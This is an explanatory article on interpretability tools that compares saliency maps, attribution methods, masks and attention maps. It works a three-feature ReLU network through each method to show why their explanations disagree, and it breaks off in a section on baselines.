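# Why saliency maps, attention maps and attribution methods give different explanations of the same model

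## What do saliency maps, masks, heat maps, attention maps, neuron activations and attributions show?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "rooster", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Most of the numbers in that chain come from training on examples rather than being written by hand, so nobody can look up the reason for a particular output. The field of explainable AI, also known as interpretability, supplies tools that score parts of the input or the network to indicate why the network produced that output. The best known are saliency maps, salient masks, heat maps, attention maps, neuron activations and attribution scores. They measure different things, and they often highlight different places for the same network and photograph, although people often read all of them as pictures of where the network "looked".

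Take a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, an example from Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A classifier, meaning a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, correctly outputs "rooster". Suppose this classifier is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which handles a photograph as a grid of patches. (Many older image networks have no attention weights, so nobody could draw an attention map for them.)

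| Tool | What it would display for the rooster |
|---|---|
| Saliency map (narrow sense) | How strongly the rooster score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel; high on the flowers |
| Attribution | How much each pixel or region added to the rooster score or took from it; high on the comb and wattle |
| Salient mask | A cut-out, perhaps the head, that keeps the label "rooster" on its own, or whose removal destroys it |
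| Attention map | The weights with which one patch draws information from every other patch |
| Neuron activation | The value of one internal unit, perhaps one that responds to red, fleshy shapes |
| Heat map | Any of these sets of numbers, as colours over the photograph |

The first two rows follow Samek and colleagues; the others are illustrations. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the rooster score, so the score is sensitive to the flowers even though they are not evidence of a rooster. This argument about the rooster photograph isn't based on a measurement. But Samek and colleagues computed both kinds of map for a photograph of a volcano, using the image classifier GoogleNet. The sensitivity was high in parts of the empty sky, while the contributions followed the shape of the mountain.

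### Scores, gradients, baselines and neurons

For the purpose of explanation, a model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns one number, *f*(*x*). A feature is any unit to which the explanation assigns a score, such as a pixel, a group of pixels, a word or a table column. A classifier returns one number per class, so an explanation requires choosing a class and using its output score as *f*(*x*). An explanation of the score for "rooster" can therefore differ from an explanation of the score for "hen" without contradicting it.

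Researchers usually take the score before the softmax, which converts all the class scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to maximise a class. The probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

The gradient of *f* is a list of *d* slopes, one for each feature. The slope for feature *i*, written ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, is the rate at which the output score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It describes the model's behaviour near the actual input and can poorly predict the effect of larger changes.

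Measuring how much a feature added requires a comparison. A pixel can't be absent from a photograph, so the comparison uses a baseline, *x*′, which is an input that represents absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or a substitute suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

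The function consists of layers, and each layer is made up of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear operation to it (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). The result is the neuron's activation.

### What each tool measures

The narrow sense of "saliency map" comes from Simonyan and colleagues, whose map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. High values mark the pixels where the smallest change would move the score the most, so the map measures sensitivity. Montavon and colleagues illustrate its limits with a network that detects cars, where sensitivity shows what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

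Attribution assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the output score. In many methods these numbers sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity with contribution on a newsgroup message that a classifier had labelled as medical. They measured contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until every word has a portion of it. Both methods picked out "sickness", "body" and "discomfort", but only layer-wise relevance propagation showed that "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" had counted against the medical label. So sensitivity and contribution can highlight many of the same words, and on this message sensitivity mainly failed to show whether a word counted for or against the label.

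A salient mask is a claim about a set of features as a whole. The set is sufficient if the model gives the same output when it receives only those features, and necessary if the model no longer gives that output when they are removed. A set can meet one condition without the other. For example, the rooster's head may be sufficient but not necessary if the tail feathers alone would also have produced the label.

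In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) made "salient mask" or "saliency mask" one of eight categories of explanation, and defined it as a subset of the input that is mainly responsible for the prediction. They do not claim to have coined the term. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, still defines it in similar words. The 2018 survey put several kinds of explanation in this category. One entry is a text method that learns "rationales", short phrases that must be enough for the prediction on their own, which fits the definition well. Other entries are the attention maps of an image-captioning network and class activation maps, which are heat maps built from a late layer's activations. The survey put integrated gradients, which Sarpong and Commey treat as an attribution method, under sensitivity analysis instead.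 Readers who see "saliency mask" in a paper therefore still have to check what the researchers computed.

Attention maps exist only for networks with an attention mechanism, mainly transformers. At each attention layer, every position (a word or an image patch) takes in information from other positions, in proportions set by the attention weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes this as routing and combining information across positions. Each layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights, so a network with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention maps for one photograph before any are merged. A large weight means that one position drew heavily on another, but it doesn't show what information moved or whether later layers used it.

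Neuron activations show the internal state of the network on one input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents the activations of one layer of an image network as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. Each channel is a detector that the network applies at every position. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, one detector responds to floppy ears. Its activations show where it fired and how strongly, but finding out whether that raised the Labrador score takes a further calculation.

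A related technique, activation maximisation, searches for an input that maximises a neuron's activation. It is used to study what the neuron responds to in general, rather than in a particular photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes this from attribution, the study of which part of an example made the network respond as it did.

Sensitivities, attributions and masks depend on which output score we choose to explain. An ordinary classifier computes attention weights and activations on the way to its output, so they are the same whether we are explaining the "rooster" score or the "hen" score. Using them to explain the rooster score requires an added assumption or calculation that connects them to it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar distinction between ways of grouping neurons for display. Grouping by activation emphasises what the network detected,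 grouping by gradient emphasises what would change its behaviour, and grouping by attribution emphasises what caused the behaviour at hand.

Any of these numbers can be drawn as a heat map, so a reader cannot tell from the colours alone which calculation produced them. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) compares three ways of computing heat maps, including sensitivity and layer-wise relevance propagation. The interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* overlays the activations of a single channel on the image as a heat map.

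"Saliency map" is a more confusing term because many researchers use it broadly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as another name for a heat map of importance scores. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) counts gradient methods, masks and methods based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players) as saliency methods. In vision science, a saliency map is a map of where people's eyes go first. Only the narrow sense, the size of the gradient, is much use for comparing explanation methods, because the broad sense covers most of the methods being compared.

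### Three kinds of inconsistency

Methods disagree, in the strict sense, when they give different answers about the same model, input and output score. Barez and colleagues report that attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations for a single prediction. The question of conflicting explanations is about this problem, which is often confused with two others.

A single method can be unstable, giving different explanations of the same model. LIME, a popular method that Guidotti and colleagues describe, generates random variations of the input, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for them. A second run draws new variations, so it can return somewhat different scores even though the model hasn't changed. According to Barez and colleagues, some attribution methods also give different explanations when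 the input is transformed in ways that don't affect the model. Using more samples would make LIME more stable, but it wouldn't remove disagreement between methods, because two stable methods can still give different explanations.

Different models can also receive different explanations. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) applies one method to two image classifiers and finds that the heat maps for GoogleNet are sparser and concentrate more on animals' faces than those for BVLC CaffeNet. Users may want to learn about such differences. Samek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same accuracy relied on largely different features. A good explanation method should reveal this.

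Two models can give identical outputs on every input but compute them differently, as Barez and colleagues note. Many attribution researchers require a method to give two such models identical scores, a condition they call implementation invariance. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the function from inputs to outputs, but someone who wants to describe the computation inside the model has no reason to accept it.

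To measure disagreement, researchers often compare the order in which two methods rank the features. Suppose one method ranks five regions of the rooster photograph as comb, wattle, beak, flowers, grass, and another ranks them as flowers, comb, wattle, beak, grass. Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference between the two ranks of each region, squares it and adds up the squares. With *n* regions and no ties, it is

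ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here the comb, the wattle and the beak each move by one place, the flowers move by three and the grass stays where it was, so the sum of the squared moves is 12 and ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means that a reader can predict almost nothing about one order from the other. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so two methods can have a rank correlation of 1 and still differ a lot on how much the top feature matters.

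### Faithfulness and plausibility

Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface that should be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Accuracy in this sense corresponds to what researchers now usually call faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects, and it differs from comprehensibility because people can understand an explanation they didn't expect.

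The survey describes a classifier, meant to tell wolves from huskies, that labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the snow. A map that traced the animal's outline would look far more sensible, but it would be wrong about the reason for the label.

Tests against human annotation therefore measure plausibility. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects and entered an object-localization contest. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winning method failed on 29.9%, but it had been trained on data showing where the objects were, while theirs had not. Their result was decent for a network trained only on image labels, but it does not establish that the classification depended on the highlighted pixels. *New Definitions and Evaluations for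 Saliency Methods* observes that researchers often judge masks in this way too, by their overlap with boxes that people have drawn.

Morcos and Leavitt argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that relying on intuition has in some cases led the field to illusory progress. Their two case studies are saliency methods and the study of single neurons. Intuition is especially tempting when two methods disagree. If one map highlights the animal and another highlights the background, a viewer will probably trust the first. With the wolf classifier, which relied on the background, that would mean rejecting the correct map.

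## How are saliency, attribution and mask scores computed?

An image classifier is too large for anyone to check a map against the arithmetic behind it. A network with three features and one hidden neuron is small enough, and the standard methods already disagree about it. Its output score is

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.4*x*₃.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common nonlinear step in a neuron. It returns its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the score is 0. At the input, it receives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and returns 0, so the score is 1.4.

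If each feature is either on (1) or off (0, its baseline value), there are eight combinations:

| Which of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are on | Score with *x*₃ off | Score with *x*₃ on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.4 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1.4 |
| *x*₂ only | 1 | 1.4 |
| Both | 1 | 1.4 |

So *x*₃ always adds 0.4. Each of the other two features adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Researchers call this saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a two-feature network of the same kind, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-feature network 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*).

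### Slopes at the input

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues starts from a linear model, *w*·*x* + *b*, where the size of each weight shows how strongly its feature affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the slopes ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. To compute them, we run the network forward on the image, pick a class score, and run backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes slopes during training, back to the pixels. A single backward pass gives the slopes for every pixel. A colour pixel has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value as the pixel's value in the map.

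In the small network, the ReLU's input is −2, so its output stays at 0 if *x*₁ or *x*₂ changes slightly. The slopes are therefore (0, 0, 0.4), with 0 for both *x*₁ and *x*₂ even though together they account for 1.0 of the 1.4.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

score of feature *i* = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, because feature *i* adds *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ to the output. The paper also shows that the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to this product when the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the calculation includes the neurons' constant terms. In this example, every feature equals 1, so multiplying changes nothing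 and the scores are again (0, 0, 0.4). The remaining 1.0 of the output comes from the constant 1 in the formula, not from any feature.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every feature whose value is 0 a score of 0, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. The product also tends to look sharper than the gradient alone, and some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

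SmoothGrad is the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed in that paper. They suspected that the speckle in gradient maps comes from slopes that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To check, they moved an image along a short line to a copy that looks identical to a person. The classification stayed correct all the way, but the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably. So they add random noise to the image many times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and average:

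SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of ∇*f*(*x* + ε) over *n* draws of ε,

where ∇*f* is the gradient and ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On an Inception image classifier, noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged this by eye, including on a random sample of 200 images, so it is evidence that the maps are clearer and only weakly evidence that they are more faithful.

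The appearance of a map also depends on how it displays the signs of the slopes. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, while positive slopes were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. A dark ball on a bright background can have negative slopes where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. It also matters whether the signs are dropped before or after averaging. The original SmoothGrad formula averages signed slopes. Sarpong and Commey write it with absolute values inside the average, and note that only the signed version is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model.

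On the small network, noise with σ = 0.2 switches the ReLU back on in only about four of every million noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives almost exactly (0, 0, 0.4). With σ = 1, which is as large as the difference between a feature being on and off, it gives about (0.37, 0.19, 0.4). With slightly more noise, *x*₁ scores higher than *x*₃.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion needs no slopes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's answer became "tennis ball", since there was also a ball in the picture. As a formula,

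occlusion score of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* at its baseline value).

Removing either *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone leaves the small network's score at 1.4, because the other input is enough to keep it there. Removing *x*₃ lowers it to 1.0. The method's scores for the three inputs are therefore (0, 0, 0.4), the same as the gradient's, although the method makes a large change to each input and the gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal one.

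The result depends on the size of the square. If one square covers both *x*₁ and *x*₂, the score falls from 1.4 to 0.4 and the square gets 1.0, far more than *x*₃. On a photograph, a small square can miss two regions that can substitute for each other. A larger square would reveal them, but it can't show how the credit divides inside it.

### From the baseline to the input

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a way around flat regions. It collects slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, where the gradient method uses only the slope at the end:

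IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the small network the point on the line is (α, α, α), so the ReLU receives 1 − 3α. It is active until α reaches 1/3 and returns zero from there on. While it is active, the slopes for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 2 and 1; afterwards both are 0. The slope for *x*₃ is 0.4 throughout. Averaging along the line gives

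- *x*₁: 1/3 × 2 = 0.667
- *x*₂: 1/3 × 1 = 0.333
- *x*₃: 1 × 0.4 = 0.4

These add up to 1.4, as completeness requires. Adding up slopes along a path gives the total change in the function, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so completeness holds for any differentiable network and for ReLU networks too.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the right total. In the small network, the ReLU is active at only 6 of 20 points, so the scores are (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and add up to 1.3, which is 7% too low. With 100 points, the ReLU is active at 33 and the total is 1.39.

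The formula is older than deep learning. Sundararajan and colleagues identify it with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. They also argued that it is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

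DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in a first version in 2016 and revised in 2017, gets from the baseline to the input in one step. It runs the network on both and records how much each neuron's value differs, written Δ. Then it works backwards, passing a multiplier along each connection. A multiplier resembles a slope, but over the full difference instead of an infinitesimal one:

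multiplier from *a* to *b* = (contribution of Δ*a* to Δ*b*) / Δ*a*.

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule of Shrikumar and colleagues defines the multiplier as the change in the output divided by the change in the input. If the change in the input is close to zero, they use the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number. To get a feature's multiplier for the network's output, they multiply the multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, then add the products.

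Between the baseline and the input, the quantity entering the ReLU in the small network changes from 1 to −2, a difference of −3, and the quantity leaving it changes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. The multiplier is −1/−3 = 1/3. The weights of *x*₁ and *x*₂ going into the ReLU are −2 and −1, and the formula subtracts the result, which contributes a further factor of −1. So the contributions are

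- *x*₁: (−2) × 1/3 × (−1) = 0.667
- *x*₂: (−1) × 1/3 × (−1) = 0.333
- *x*₃: 0.4

The scores match those of Integrated Gradients, because with a single ReLU the multiplier of 1/3 is the fraction of the line on which the ReLU was active. In deeper networks the two methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks whose outputs are equal on every input. The first computes ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and the second ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂)). At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both return 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, because it depends on where the 1 is subtracted. This violates implementation invariance, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

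### Averaging over every order

Another way to go from the baseline to the input is to switch the features on one after another. The order then matters a great deal. If *x*₁ comes before *x*₂, it gets the full 1 and *x*₂ gets nothing, and if it comes after, the reverse. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, is the average over all orders. Written as a sum over sets *S* of features that are already on, it is

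φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is the output score with only the features in *S* on, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *d* is the number of features in total. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before feature *i* in a random order.

For *x*₁ there are four possible sets:

| Already on | Weight | What *x*₁ adds |
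|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1/6 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 1/6 | 1 |
| *x*₂ and *x*₃ | 1/3 | 0 |

The average is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for *x*₂, while *x*₃ adds 0.4 in every order. So the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which also add up to 1.4. The last row of the table is the occlusion score of *x*₁, the effect of removing it when everything else is on. The Shapley value averages this number with the other three.

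The result no longer reflects the larger weight on *x*₁, because switching a feature fully on skips the gradual stretch where the weights matter. Integrated Gradients gave *x*₁ twice the share of *x*₂ because *x*₁ contributed two thirds of the decrease that brought the ReLU to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes everything to *x*₁, because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley values are half each. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

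Researchers used Shapley values to explain predictions before deep learning became widespread. Sarpong and Commey trace this use to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained individual classifications and sampled orders at random to save time. The name most people know, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that, once "off" is defined, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties they considered desirable. They defined "off" by averaging the model's output over data that share the known features. With a single baseline of zeros, as here, "off" means zero.

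Exact Shapley values require the score of all 2ᵈ combinations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's best-known method for estimating them, uses a regression:

1. Draw on/off combinations *z*, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is on and 0 if it is off.
2. Run the model on each one, with the "off" features replaced.
3. Fit the additive formula *g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ_d *z*_d to the model's outputs by least squares, giving a combination with *k* features on the weight (*d* − 1) / (C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)), where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *d*.

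The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off. Programs therefore leave those two combinations out of the regression and instead require φ₀ to equal the baseline score and φ₁ to φ_d to add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

With three features, the six remaining combinations all get the same weight, 1/3. With only *x*₁ on, the model returns 1 and the formula φ₁, so the error is 1 − φ₁. With only *x*₁ off, the model returns 1.4 and the formula 1.4 − φ₁, so the error is φ₁. The sum of these two squared errors, (1 − φ₁)² + φ₁², is smallest at φ₁ = 0.5. The same calculation gives φ₂ = 0.5, and φ₃ = 0.4 leaves no error on the two combinations where only *x*₃ is on or only *x*₃ is off. These values satisfy the condition on the total, so KernelSHAP returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which are the Shapley values. The additive formula still misses the model's output by 0.5 on the other four combinations,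 because no set of three separate scores can reproduce the effect of two features that replace each other.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

KernelSHAP is a modification of LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced a year earlier. LIME also fits an additive formula to on/off versions of the input. For text the units are words, and for images they are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels that the method greys out to switch them off. It first draws at random how many units to keep and then which ones. Each version gets the weight

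exp(−*D*²/σ²),

where *D* is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user sets. Finally LIME selects at most *K* units and fits their coefficients by weighted least squares. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a random forest with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of an Inception image network took about ten minutes.

Unlike the weights in KernelSHAP, these weights depend on a judgement about what counts as nearby, and in the small network that judgement determines the scores. Suppose the sample contains only the original input and the three versions that drop one feature. The model's outputs are 1.4 for the original, 1.4 without *x*₁, 1.4 without *x*₂ and 1.0 without *x*₃. A formula with a constant and three coefficients fits these four numbers exactly, with coefficients (0, 0, 0.4).

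Now suppose that all eight combinations count equally. Then each coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off:

- *x*₁: 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5
- *x*₂: 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5
- *x*₃: 1.15 − 0.75 = 0.4

LIME's scores now match the Shapley values because no interaction in this network involves more than two features. With three-way interactions, the equally weighted fit would generally give different scores. The fitted formula has a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 1.65 for the actual input, while the model returns 1.4. KernelSHAP prevents this gap by requiring its formula to match the model's output for the actual input.

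Between these extremes the answer slides continuously. If the fit uses all eight combinations with LIME's weights, and *D*² is the number of features that are off, the coefficients are (*q*, *q*, 0.4) with

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²)).

With a width of σ = 1, *q* = 0.27 and *x*₃ ranks first. With a width of σ = 2, *q* = 0.44 and *x*₁ and *x*₂ tie for first. The ranking changes at a width of about 1.57. Nothing about the network makes one width a better choice than the other, and a user who accepts a software package's default makes this choice without noticing.

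### Looking for a mask

A mask selects features instead of giving each one a score. The most direct version of the problem is to find the smallest set of features that keeps the score at or above some level when all the others are off. In the table of eight combinations, *x*₁ alone keeps the score at 1, and so does *x*₂ alone, while *x*₃ alone gives only 0.4. There are therefore two smallest masks for a level of 1, and a program that returns only one of them gives its user an incomplete answer. For a level of 1.4, the smallest masks are *x*₃ together with either *x*₁ or *x*₂.

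With thousands of pixels, nobody can try every set. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi turned the search into an optimisation problem over soft masks, where a pixel can be partly deleted. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, with *m*ᵢ as the degree to which the mask deletes pixel *i* (0 for untouched, 1 for fully deleted), the method looks for the mask that minimises

*f*(*x* after deletion) + λ × Σ *m*ᵢ + μ × TV(*m*).

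The first term favours deletions that lower the score. The second applies a penalty of λ for each deleted pixel, which keeps the mask small. The third, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth, connected regions. A program starts from an initial mask and improves it step by step using the gradient of this expression.

The three features of the small network have no neighbours, so the third term drops out. With λ = 0.45, the candidates come out as follows:

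| Features deleted | Score left | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| *x*₃ | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All three | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Deleting *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone adds a penalty of 0.45 without lowering the model's output, and partial deletions do no better. The best mask deletes both, the only case so far in which a method identifies the two features as a unit. This happens only when λ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Below that range the best mask deletes everything, and above it the best mask deletes nothing.

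*Extremal Perturbations*, a follow-up that Sarpong and Commey describe, removes the dependence on λ by fixing the size of the mask in advance. The result still depends on whether the search looks for the feature whose deletion lowers the score most or the one that best preserves the score on its own, and both searches are legitimate. With the size fixed at one feature, the first search selects *x*₃, whose deletion lowers the score by 0.4, and the second selects *x*₁ or *x*₂.

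RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, avoids optimisation and uses random masks. It switches each feature on with probability *p*, runs the model on the result, and repeats this *N* times. The score of a feature is

φᵢ = 1/(*N* × *p*) × the sum of (output × *z*ᵢ) over the *N* masks,

where *z*ᵢ is now 1 if the mask keeps the feature. In the long run, this is the average output over the masks in which the feature is on. For *p* = 1/2, those averages are the ones from the LIME calculation: 1.2, 1.2 and 1.15. All three are high because they include the general level of the output, which averages 0.95 over all eight combinations. RISE scores therefore don't add up to anything in particular, and only their differences are informative. With a difference this small, a modest number of random masks could easily put *x*₃ first by chance.

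### The results side by side

Each method's figure is correct and can be confirmed from the network's formula, so the disagreement is not due to a software bug. The slope for *x*₁ at the input is zero, and *x*₁ raises the score by 1 if it comes first and by 0.5 on average over all the orders.

Completeness doesn't single out one set of scores either, since (0.667, 0.333, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) both add up to 1.4. As Wang and colleagues note, one output score can't determine *d* separate shares without further conditions. The methods differ in the conditions they add, often implicitly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods, including most of those here, amount to fitting a linear model to the network over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error.

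| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | *x*₃ |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | *x*₃ |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | *x*₃ |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | *x*₃ |
| LIME, at most one feature dropped | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | *x*₃ |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 1.4 | *x*₁ |
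| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 1.4 | *x*₁ |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ tied |
| LIME, all eight combinations equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ tied |
| RISE (*p* = 1/2, long-run average) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 3.55 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ tied |
| Smallest mask that keeps the score at 1 or more | – | – | – | – | *x*₁ alone or *x*₂ alone |
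| Best deletion mask (λ = 0.45) | – | – | – | – | *x*₁ and *x*₂ as a pair |

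## Why do the methods differ even when every calculation is exact?

The methods gave the small network different scores because they compute different quantities, all of which people call importance. Some measure a slope, while others measure a share of the output. Methods also differ in what they substitute for a missing feature, how they divide an effect that several features produce together, how far from the input they evaluate the model, and whether they score pixels or regions. The program that draws the map can add further differences. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the heat map or ranking.

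### Slopes and contributions

Saturation is the reason *x*₁ has a slope of 0 in the small network but a Shapley value of 0.5. Slopes and contributions can also conflict in a model with no saturation at all. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a formula that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

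*C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂.

Suppose a person has put $100,000 into an investment that returns $1.05 per dollar and $1,000 into one that returns $10 per dollar. The slopes, or weights, are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions, measured from a baseline of zero, are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. The two rankings are opposite, but both are correct. Han and colleagues show that the main methods differ in the same way whenever the model is linear. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

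Changing a column's units or zero point also affects the two quantities differently. If the first column is in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 1,050, which is larger than the second column's, while its contribution is still $105,000. Subtracting the average from each column, a common step before training, leaves the slopes the same, but gradient times input then measures from the average investor rather than from zero, so a person with an average first investment gets a score of 0 for it. The simulation study *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates how common ways of scaling and encoding data affect the quality of explanations.

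### Baselines and masking

So far the small network has had a baseline of (0, 0, 0). Moving the baseline to (1, 0, 0) removes the disagreement between Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and the gradient:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.667, 0.333, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.4) |

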